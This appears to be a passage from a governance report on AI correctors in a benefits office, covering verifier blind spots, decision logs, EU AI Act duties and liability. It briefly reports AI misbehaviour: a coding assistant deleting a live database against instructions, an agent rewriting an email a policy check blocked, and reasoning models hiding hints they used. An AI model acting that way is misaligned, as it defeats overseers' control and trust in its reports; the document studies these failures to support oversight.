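When the office installs a new primary model under an old corrector, the trigger may fire less often, either because the new model makes fewer errors or because its errors are harder to spot. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a test in which one fixed model checked maths answers from models of increasing size. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. At those rates, fewer errors get through only if the new model makes less than about a fifth as many as the old one. This is only indirect evidence about updates in service, but it is a reason for the office to put the old corrector back into shadow mode on the day the new model arrives. If the corrector now fixes fewer decisions and spoils as many as before, the new model's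 error rate may have fallen below the break-even rate.

A calibration can become invalid when the cases change, even if the software stays the same. For example, the limit on harm that Pham Cong and colleagues prove for GUARD no longer applies once new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Signs of such a change include the corrector suddenly changing 6% of decisions instead of 3%, or the trigger's scores clustering near the threshold, but the harm itself is visible only in cases that have been checked.

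Corrected outputs can also be used for training. If the office trains its next model on its final decisions, the training data will include every error the trigger missed as a correct answer. If the office keeps only the final decisions, nobody can later see what the primary model got wrong.

Rajput and colleagues tried a version of this loop. A cheap model answered maths questions, a checker rejected some of the answers, and the cheap model then trained on a stronger model's replacements for the rejected ones. By the checker's measure, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round. The true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%, while that of a copy that received no training stayed near 13%. The training was damaging the model, but the operator could not see this because all the operator's figures came from the checker. The researchers ran the training only once, so another run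 may give different error rates, but the gap between the checker's figure and the true rate is far too large to dismiss.

The remedy is for caseworkers to check a random sample of final decisions from scratch, whether or not the trigger fired. Checking 100 a day at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours of casework daily and cover 3,000 decisions in a month.

Stacking correctors adds less safety than their number suggests. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works through an example in which half of all answers are right before any checks. Each check passes every right answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones.

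| Number of checks | Wrong among accepted answers, independent checks | Wrong among accepted answers, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The correlation between two checks on the same wrong answer is 0.3 in the last column. An error that passes the early checks tends to pass later checks of the same kind too. If some errors pass every check, adding more checks can't remove them. Han's results are theoretical. Real checks also reject some right answers, and when they do, adding more checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable. In the office, a warning sign is a growing number of applications that one corrector changes and another changes back.

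Finally, staff may stop checking the combined system. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that usually warned them of events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to warn them about, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and co-authors showed radiologists breast X-rays with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% and 46% of the time.

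In the benefits office, the signs would be caseworkers approving nearly every proposed correction and spending less and less time on each. The office can test staff by including some of the known errors used to test the trigger among the proposed corrections. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into baggage scans. A simpler measure is to have caseworkers enter their own answer before they see the proposal.

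People are still hard to replace for finding failures that raise no alarm. In Wu's earlier study of the same production system, someone reading the output as an ordinary user discovered about 70% of them. During the new study, the monitor itself had ten such failures. In one, it twice reported a current fault in a component that was working, and both times a person caught the error by reading the report sceptically.

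### Recalibrating, rolling back and retiring

The office should recalibrate when the mix of cases has changed but the corrector still gives good answers on the cases it receives. To do this, it collects new labelled cases, sets a new threshold and tests it in shadow mode. If the corrector itself now gives worse answers, a higher threshold will limit the damage, but only refitting the corrector on new cases will restore its usefulness. Recalibrating on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, is a useful minimum, but the office should also recalibrate after any change to the primary model, the forms or the benefit rules.

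When the random checks turn up serious harm that nobody can explain, the office should roll back before investigating. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole deployed configuration, not just the model, as the unit to restore. If the office updated its payslip reader and its corrector in the same week, restoring only the old corrector would create an untested combination.

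Rolling back can fail too. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, it succeeded in 78% of attempts when the sensors were noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore puts a test of rollback and monitoring before full deployment. The office could practice a rollback on a quiet afternoon by restoring last month's configuration and checking that it reproduces last month's decisions on a set of stored applications.

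An organisation can retire a corrector when it no longer fixes clearly more decisions than it spoils. If employers have moved to a standard payslip and the corrector for pay periods fixed three decisions last month and spoiled four, the office can return it to shadow for another month and then remove it. Before removing it, the office has to run the remaining correctors without it, since some of them may have learned from decisions it had already changed. Organisations have little established practice to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in hospitals, found that many studies call for rules on withdrawing models but few show how organisations withdraw them.

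Other corrections are worth keeping but belong in the next version of the primary model. Good candidates are corrections that occur often, have stayed the same for months, and fix errors in how the model interprets its inputs, such as treating monthly pay as weekly.

Gorban and colleagues give a further reason for absorbing corrections. Their separation theorems require decisions that vary in many dimensions, and a long cascade of correctors can disturb that structure. Interiorisation, described earlier, is meant to restore the structure so that new correctors work well again. It can use simulated cases as well as real ones.

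The office should change that step by having caseworkers confirm the corrected system's labels, at least for the kinds of case the new version is supposed to learn. Otherwise the new version would learn from labels that include the errors the trigger misses. The training set also needs many ordinary cases that the model already gets right. Rajput and colleagues trained only on rejected answers, and after repeated rounds their models failed on almost everything.

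Once the new version has any approval it needs, the office can run it in shadow beside the old model and its correctors. It can then fill in the four-way table again, with the old system's decisions as "before" and the new model's as "after". If the new version goes live, the old pay-period corrector can keep running in shadow for a few weeks. Each correct change it still proposes is a correction that the new model failed to learn.

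## Recording each correction

Shadow runs, four-way tables and rollbacks all depend on stored decisions, including the outputs that the corrector replaced.

### What a decision record contains

A decision record should include what the system received, what each part did and what reached the applicant, so that someone who wasn't involved can reconstruct the decision. The cleaner's record might look like this.

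| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | application 48213, 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Input | references to the form and payslip in the case file, with a hash of each |
| Primary model's output | refuse; pay read as 1,240 a week; full text of the draft letter |
| Trigger | score 0.81, threshold 0.70, fired; yearly income 64,480 from the model, 14,880 from the payslip |
| Other checks | two ran, neither fired |
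| Versions | primary model 5.2, payslip reader 3.1, trigger 12, pay-period corrector 2.3, override rule 4, benefit rules of April 2026 |
| Correction | pay 212 a month |
| Output delivered | payment of 212 a month; letter sent at 15:00 |
| Notice given | letter states that software made the decision and a second component changed it |
| Human action | none; override rule 4 doesn't require any |

The hashes show whether anyone has changed the form or payslip since the decision. If the office rents its model, it has to copy the exact version from the provider's response. Anthropic's API, for example, returns the name of the model that answered but no trigger score, so the office must add its own score.

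One missing field can make a whole class of questions unanswerable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this for rules that a program can check. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, whether the rule was followed is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. In the benefits office, a caseworker has to approve any change from payment to refusal. Without a field for that approval, the records couldn't show whether the office followed its own rule.

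The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. An auditor can't tell from a log that shows only the sent email whether the agent fixed the problem or evaded the check.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each component, including any model that evaluates another model's answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives responsibility for keeping agents' records consistent to whoever runs the layer that connects them. An office that connects a rented model to its own corrector is in a similar position, and can link the two sets of logs most simply with a shared case number.

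### Three questions about the cleaner's case

The record suggests that the original refusal would have stood without the corrector, because the letter was ready and neither of the other checks had been triggered. Without the entry for those checks, the office would know that the corrector changed the decision but not whether something else would have stopped the refusal.

The office can also check whether last month's threshold would have changed the result. If the threshold was 0.85 in August, the cleaner's score of 0.81 would not have passed, and she would have received a refusal. This assumes that trigger 12 was already in use in August. If the office has replaced the trigger since then, it has to run the old one on the stored form and payslip, because the old trigger might have given her a different score.

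The office can look for other people the same corrector affected by searching for pay-period corrector 2.3. The search returns every application the corrector handled, including those it left unchanged. If the fault turns out to be in the payslip reader, the office has to search for reader 3.1 instead and will probably get a much longer list. Neither search identifies applicants whom the trigger should have sent to the corrector but didn't.

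### Decisions the corrector left alone

A log of corrections omits the errors that the trigger missed. The office also can't use it to find the applicants who were refused in August with scores between 0.70 and 0.85, whose applications the corrector would handle today. The office should therefore store a record of every decision. At 5 kilobytes each, 10,000 records a day take up about 18 gigabytes a year, not counting the documents they refer to.

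As in the shadow run, caseworkers have to check a sample of these decisions. They learn more per hour if they check a larger share of the cases just below the threshold. Suppose 8,500 uncorrected decisions score below 0.50 each day and 600 score between 0.50 and 0.70. Over a month, caseworkers check 1,000 from each group and find 5 errors in the lower group and 100 in the higher group.

Simply adding these up gives an error rate of 5.3%, which is far too high because borderline cases are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its real size gives (0.5% × 8,500 + 10% × 600) / 9,100, or about 1.1%. The office can make this adjustment only if it records each case's chance of selection. The checks on the borderline group also help the office decide whether to lower the threshold.

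### Replaying a decision

An investigator may want to run the system again to see whether it makes the same decision. This works for the payslip rule and the threshold, which give the same result every time. A language model may not, because it usually generates words partly at random. Even with a fixed random seed, small rounding differences between computers can change a word and everything after it. The provider may also have withdrawn the old version of the model.

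*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI agent OpenClaw, concludes that even a complete set of inputs can't guarantee a unique explanation of what an agent did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reports the same fundamental limit on reconstruction.

The office should therefore store the model's original output rather than rely on regenerating it. It can then replay the trigger and any rule-based corrector exactly, whatever has happened to the primary model. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether a decision was due to chance. If the model refuses the cleaner in 95 of 100 new runs, the original refusal probably wasn't caused by random word choice, and other applicants with similar payslips may be at risk.

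### Records that show tampering

A record is weak evidence if the people under investigation could have edited it. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels:

- no protection;
- an append-only log, in which nobody can delete or reorder entries;
- a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it;
- digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the original system.

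In a hash chain, each record R_t gets a code

h_t = H(R_t, h_(t−1))

where H is a hash function. If someone changes the cleaner's score from 0.81 to 0.61, her record's code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recompute all the later codes. The office can guard against this by sending the latest code to an outside auditor every evening. No chain can reveal a decision that the software never recorded, so the office should also compare the number of records with the number of letters sent.

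Recording each correction adds a modest delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, which checks an agent's tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the policy check, and more than 23.1 milliseconds in one call out of 100. That delay is negligible for a benefits letter but too long for the pendulum controller described earlier, whose network had to answer within 4 milliseconds. A machine like that has to write its log separately from its control loop.

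### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification.

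Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, as *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) notes. The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, for logs they control. It also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which is one reason to record each notice.

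The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that started using its system in 2026 may have until 2030. Adding a corrector after December 2027 might count as a significant change and end the exemption early.

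The technical details remain unsettled. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that a draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. The paper criticises the Act for requiring "traceability" without defining it, and for treating a chain of several services and a model as one system. On that reading, Article 12 does not expressly require the office to log the primary model's output separately from the corrector's.

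### Retention and privacy

The six-month minimum for deployers may be too short. If an applicant can appeal for a year, the office needs the record for at least that long. But the records contain details of people's pay and sometimes their illnesses, and data protection law doesn't allow the office to keep such data longer than it needs to. The six-month minimum doesn't apply where that law provides otherwise.

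One compromise is to keep the full record until the appeal period ends, then delete the documents and the applicant's identity but keep the scores, versions and decisions. The office could still compare correctors over several years, but it could no longer notify people affected by a fault it discovered later. For incident reports, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators.

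Deletion also conflicts with hash chains, because removing a record breaks the link to the next one. The office can avoid this by encrypting each applicant's data with a separate key and building the chain from the encrypted version. Destroying the key then makes the data unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Hashing the unencrypted data would be less safe, because anyone could hash every monthly income from 0 to 10,000 and find the match, unless the office had mixed in a secret random number.

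### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the device would also record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that applies ethical rules to its actions. An investigator could then discover why the robot had made a wrong decision.

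*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so someone has to secure the data soon after an accident.

The draft is weaker than the proposal. It requires each operational record to contain the time and a checksum, but the sensor readings, the movements and the "robot decision code and reason" are optional. The checksum is also non-cryptographic, so it detects accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters a record can compute a new one.

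*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers investigated the accident using interviews and data from the black box. Such an exercise tests the procedure, but it can't show how often the black box's data would help establish the cause of a real accident.

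Recording standards for road vehicles are more developed. The standard IEEE 1616 has covered crash recorders since 2004. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule extended the period these devices must capture before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 requires a separate recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. This recorder doesn't have to store camera images, so it can show that the car braked by itself but not what the software had detected.

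For the car with a braking controller, a useful record would also include the measured distance to the obstacle and the switching distance at that moment. If these were 43.1 m and 43.2 m, the switch followed the rule, and an investigator can then check whether the sensor measured the distance correctly.

### How much of an agent's decision investigators can reconstruct

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to fulfill one request. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* found that investigators can often trace an action back through the session log to the user's request. They can classify the action as instructed, as an interpretation of a vague instruction, as the agent's own initiative, or as impossible to determine.

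Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, compared six widely used formats for agent logs, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The formats covered three to six (42.9% to 85.7%) of seven properties of a decision, such as who authorised it and under which policy. The agent's reasoning was the only gap that occurred regardless of format.

These numbers are preliminary. Solozobov wrote the scoring software and tested each format on a single worked example taken from it. The results measure what the examples contained, not how accurately a person would reconstruct a real incident.

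*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) applies the method to 140 invented cases and three public incidents. In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. All three incidents have records of the destructive action, but no single record shows who or what had authorised it. Solozobov calls it the "container fallacy" to assume that a log is sufficient because it exists. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security standards, addresses part of this gap. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), OWASP asks in its AI standard for the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome when an agent initiates a security-critical action.

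Some information can be recovered even without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method, which must be in place before the incident, that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the competing methods scored no more than 4%, so the paper may count correct answers more strictly.

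### The recorded reason and the real one

The trigger's recorded reason can be exact because a program compared 64,480 with 14,880, and the difference raised the score. The primary model's reason is less certain. Its draft letter said that the cleaner earned too much, but the model may have refused her because of something else on the form and then written a plausible explanation.

This doubt also applies to reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may mention hints more often, but a stored chain of thought is still text the model produced, not a record of the computation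 behind the decision.

The claim that a black box can reveal why a robot acted is therefore strongest when the box records the calculation itself, as with a governor that follows explicit rules. For a neural network, the office can test a stated reason by changing the input. For example, it can mark the cleaner's pay as monthly and run the primary model another 100 times. If refusals fall from 95 to 3, the pay period almost certainly mattered, though other details may have contributed. The record should keep this result separate from the reason in the letter and include the test date and model version.

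## Deciding who answers for a corrected decision

A good record shows which component produced a wrong decision, but not who should answer for it. Suppose the benefits office rents its primary model from one company and buys its corrector from another. When something goes wrong, the two companies, the office and the caseworker on duty can each blame the others.

### Three wrong decisions

A warehouse worker earns 1,240 a week, and the primary model correctly refuses his application. The payslip reader misreads "weekly" as "monthly", so the trigger fires and the corrector changes the refusal to a payment of 212 a month. Five months later, the office discovers the mistake and asks him to repay 1,060.

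A kitchen porter earns 1,240 a month, but the primary model treats this as weekly pay, as it did with the cleaner. This time the payslip is blurred, and the trigger's score is only 0.66, below the threshold of 0.70. The correction therefore doesn't run, and the wrong refusal goes out.

A father of two applies to renew his payment, and the primary model correctly approves the renewal. The corrector then proposes a refusal, which a caseworker has to confirm. She confirms it after three minutes, although a proper check takes ten, because she has 150 such proposals to review in a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

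The table lists what each party could have known or changed beforehand.

| | Warehouse worker | Kitchen porter | Father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the primary model | little, since the model was right | could test for confused pay periods and retrain | little, since the model was right |
| Supplier of the corrector | could test it on misread payslips | could report how many errors the trigger misses at each threshold | could report how often it spoils a right approval |
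| Benefits office | could require a second source of income data | chose the threshold | chose the workload |
| Caseworker on duty | never saw the case | never saw the case | could reject the proposal, but had no time to find out whether she should |

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias reasons in five steps:

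1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they had enough control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator control by describing how the machine will behave. The operator therefore answers for what it does within that description, and the manufacturer for anything else.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works. Its maker can't predict its behaviour, and if it is a neural network, nobody can read off what it has learned.
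4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it knows more than its operator, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society can't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

If the first four steps are right, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of what these machines do. The fifth step rules out avoiding this problem by simply not using the machines.

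The third step only partly fits the benefits office. The office's primary model is frozen, although nobody can read its weights. The corrector may change each time the office adds a confirmed error, but a staff member will have approved that change.

Most of the disagreement is about the first step. Nobody could have predicted that the porter's application would score 0.66. But if the trigger catches 80% of the 500 daily errors, the office knew when it set the threshold that about 100 would get through every day. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one.

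The office seems to deserve blame for a wrong decision even if it couldn't know which decisions would be wrong. An employer who leaves a saw unguarded doesn't know which worker it will injure, but people still blame him because he knew the risk and could have bought a guard. The office likewise knew its error rate and could have paid for a lower threshold. If it never measured the rate, it was careless, and people are ordinarily blamed for carelessness too.

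Daniel Tigard replies differently in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), where he argues that blame is only one of several ways of holding people responsible, and that the others can still work when nobody is at fault. The porter, for example, can still demand that the office explain and correct her refusal.

Both replies leave a smaller gap. The porter may be wrongly refused even if every party tested properly, disclosed what it found and chose a defensible threshold. In that case probably nobody deserves blame, but somebody still has to pay her, and the office can decide who before the first mistake happens.

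### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. Such an operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish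 accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that consider only their mistakes.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving without a corrector. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it while the computer was driving. The board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

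Elish picked her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is. But the father's refusal fits the idea closely. The decision record includes the caseworker's name and the time of her approval, but doesn't mention the other 149 proposals she had that day. The office can correct this by recording, with each approval, how long the file was open and how many cases were waiting.

The warehouse worker and the porter had no caseworker who could take the blame. They bore the consequences themselves. He was left with a debt, and she had the trouble of appealing.

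### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

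In the warehouse worker's case, tracking failed because the system responded to a misread word instead of his income. Tracing succeeds if a manager approved the rule that lets the corrector turn refusals into payments and knew how often it would be wrong. Tracing also succeeds for the porter's refusal if whoever set the threshold knew how often it would produce wrong decisions. Tracking is harder to judge in the porter's case, because the office may have weighed the harm of wrong refusals sensibly when it set the threshold and still have a trigger that works badly on blurred payslips.

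The father's refusal is the only one a person approved. She had three minutes, which wasn't enough to understand the proposal, so tracing leads instead to the manager who gave her 150 proposals. A decision that nobody reviews can therefore be under better human control than one that a person approved without understanding it, provided somebody understood and accepted the rule behind the unreviewed decision.

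The two conditions set no minimum level of understanding or responsiveness. They are more useful for finding weak points in a design than for certifying that it has none.

### Human oversight and feedback loops in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight take effect together with its logging duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.

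Even with that awareness, the father's caseworker would not have had seven more minutes. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A court might find that giving an overseer 150 proposals a day breaches this requirement, but neither article sets a minimum time per case.

Article 15, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows providers to make systems robust through backup or fail-safe plans, so a corrector or fallback can help meet the Act's requirements. It also requires providers of systems that "continue to learn" in service to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule would cover a corrector that updates itself from its own past decisions, but probably not a frozen model with a fixed corrector, even if the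 office later trains the next version on the current one's uncorrected mistakes. The office should check for that loop whatever the law requires.

### When adding a corrector makes the office a provider

The Act places most duties on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* text counts as a provider any public authority that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A benefits office that built its system around a rented general-purpose model is therefore probably already the provider, and adding a corrector doesn't change that.

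An office that bought a finished benefits system starts as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* text, it becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification. Such a change has to meet two conditions:

- the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements);
- it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

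A corrector that automatically reverses refusals changes the system's accuracy and the role of its human overseers, both of which the EU AI Act regulates. If the original conformity assessment didn't cover the corrector, adding it is probably a "substantial modification" under the Act. Recital 128 supports this reading by giving a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

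The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Since the amendments of July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An office that builds on a general-purpose model should look for such a clause before it signs a contract.

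Article 25 also requires the provider and any component supplier, including the corrector's, to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The office should ask for the trigger's miss rate and the corrector's spoil rate at several thresholds, and for notice before every update.

It is uncertain how regulators will draw these lines. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Separate draft guidelines address which systems count as high-risk, and the law firm Arthur Cox says they cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the final version keeps that scope,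 the office using the corrector could hardly argue that the corrector is a harmless separate tool.

### Planning changes in advance

An office that needed a new assessment for every adjustment would be slow to fix a bad threshold. The Act's definition allows for changes that the provider planned beforehand. Recital 128 does the same for systems that keep learning, if the provider determined the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them.

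The US Food and Drug Administration's August 2025 guidance for medical devices describes a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but a change outside the plan generally needs one.

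A plan for the benefits office could allow any threshold between 0.65 and 0.80, require 2,000 checked cases before each change, and set a limit on spoiled decisions. The office could then have lowered the threshold to 0.65 in days, which would have sent the porter's application to the corrector. The plan would not cover letting the corrector turn payments into refusals without a caseworker. The FDA's guidance does not apply to a benefits office, but a provider could submit such a plan for its first assessment under the AI Act.

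### The right to an explanation and the right to contest

Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, a person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The porter and the father could both ask. The deployer should tell the father that one component approved his renewal and another proposed the refusal, because that fact matters most to his appeal. An explanation such as "We used software to help assess your application" would omit it.

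The office gives the explanation, even if a supplier caused the error. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. The law firm Steptoe says that anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. But Article 86 doesn't itself require anyone to decide the case again. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to limit Article 86's practical effect.

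The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A national law that allows a public body to make such decisions must include suitable safeguards, usually a way to reach a human and contest the result. A caseworker's approval does not necessarily take the father's refusal outside this rule. European data protection authorities have said that a person's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and her review is more than a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it draws strongly on it. If caseworkers approve almost every refusal the corrector proposes, a court could treat the proposal as the decision.

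### Liability for a defective corrector

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that EU product liability law treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. They are liable for damage from a defective product even if they were not at fault, so their liability doesn't depend on the control that Matthias requires for blame.

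Control still matters for deciding which company pays. Suppose a car maker sends its customers a new braking module as a software update. On a wet road the module brakes at the dry-road distance, and the car hits someone. The car maker kept control after the sale through its updates, so it can't defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. The module's supplier is liable too. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component is liable if the manufacturer integrated the component itself or had it integrated under its control. If a garage had installed a different module without the car maker's involvement, the garage could be liable, since EUbusiness reports that the law holds responsible anyone who modifies a product outside the maker's control. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to provide an update,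 such as one that closes a security hole.

All this does little for the porter. The directive provides compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not for purely financial loss, which is what a wrongly refused benefit normally causes. She would have to use the appeal system or sue under national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in such claims.

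### Accountability as a control loop

Laws assign duties but don't specify how an office should notice that it is failing to meet them. In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) proposes treating this as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The organisation turns its values into measurable limits, monitors the system in service and intervenes when it crosses one. The organisation should choose the smallest intervention that brings the system back within limits, such as a stricter threshold, more human review or a return to an earlier version.

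The design has six layers, from translating values into limits up to governance. A board approves the limits and authorises rollbacks, a council represents the people affected, and a redress officer handles appeals. In one of Basir's three examples, a system that decides who is eligible for benefits gives applicants "explanation receipts" and keeps its decisions reversible.

One of the limits can be tried out on the benefits office. Basir measures how far people keep their say in decisions as

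A_p = 1 − N_auto / N_total

where N_auto is the number of decisions made by automation alone, and suggests a minimum of 0.80. If caseworkers review 150 of 10,000 decisions, A_p is 0.015. Reaching 0.80 would take 8,000 reviews a day, or 1,333 hours of casework. But Basir counts a decision as automation-only if it lacks meaningful review, a chance to override it "or contestability". If that means lacking all three, a right of appeal raises A_p to 1 without a single review. The same office is either far below the limit or perfect, depending on how one reads a definition. The father's refusal would count as a reviewed decision unless somebody judged that three minutes wasn't a meaningful review.

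Nobody has tested Basir's framework. His sample scorecard has an empty results column, his case studies describe designs without reporting data, and he leaves implementation and evaluation to future work. He also says the framework doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within its limits. Still, his list of roles is a useful starting point because it separates the people who set a limit from those who monitor it and those who hear complaints.

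### An allocation for the benefits office

| Duty | Who has it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | the head of benefits, by name | written reasons, with the expected number of missed and spoiled decisions |
| Measure missed and spoiled decisions | an analyst outside the benefits department | publishes the figures every month |
| Switch the corrector off | any shift supervisor | at once, without asking |
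| Switch it on again | the head of benefits | after a shadow run that the analyst has checked |
| Approve a change from payment to refusal | a caseworker | at most 45 a day |
| Hear appeals | a caseworker from another team, then a tribunal | power to reverse the decision and order a search for similar ones |
| Give notice of updates and known failures | both suppliers | by contract, before the update takes effect |
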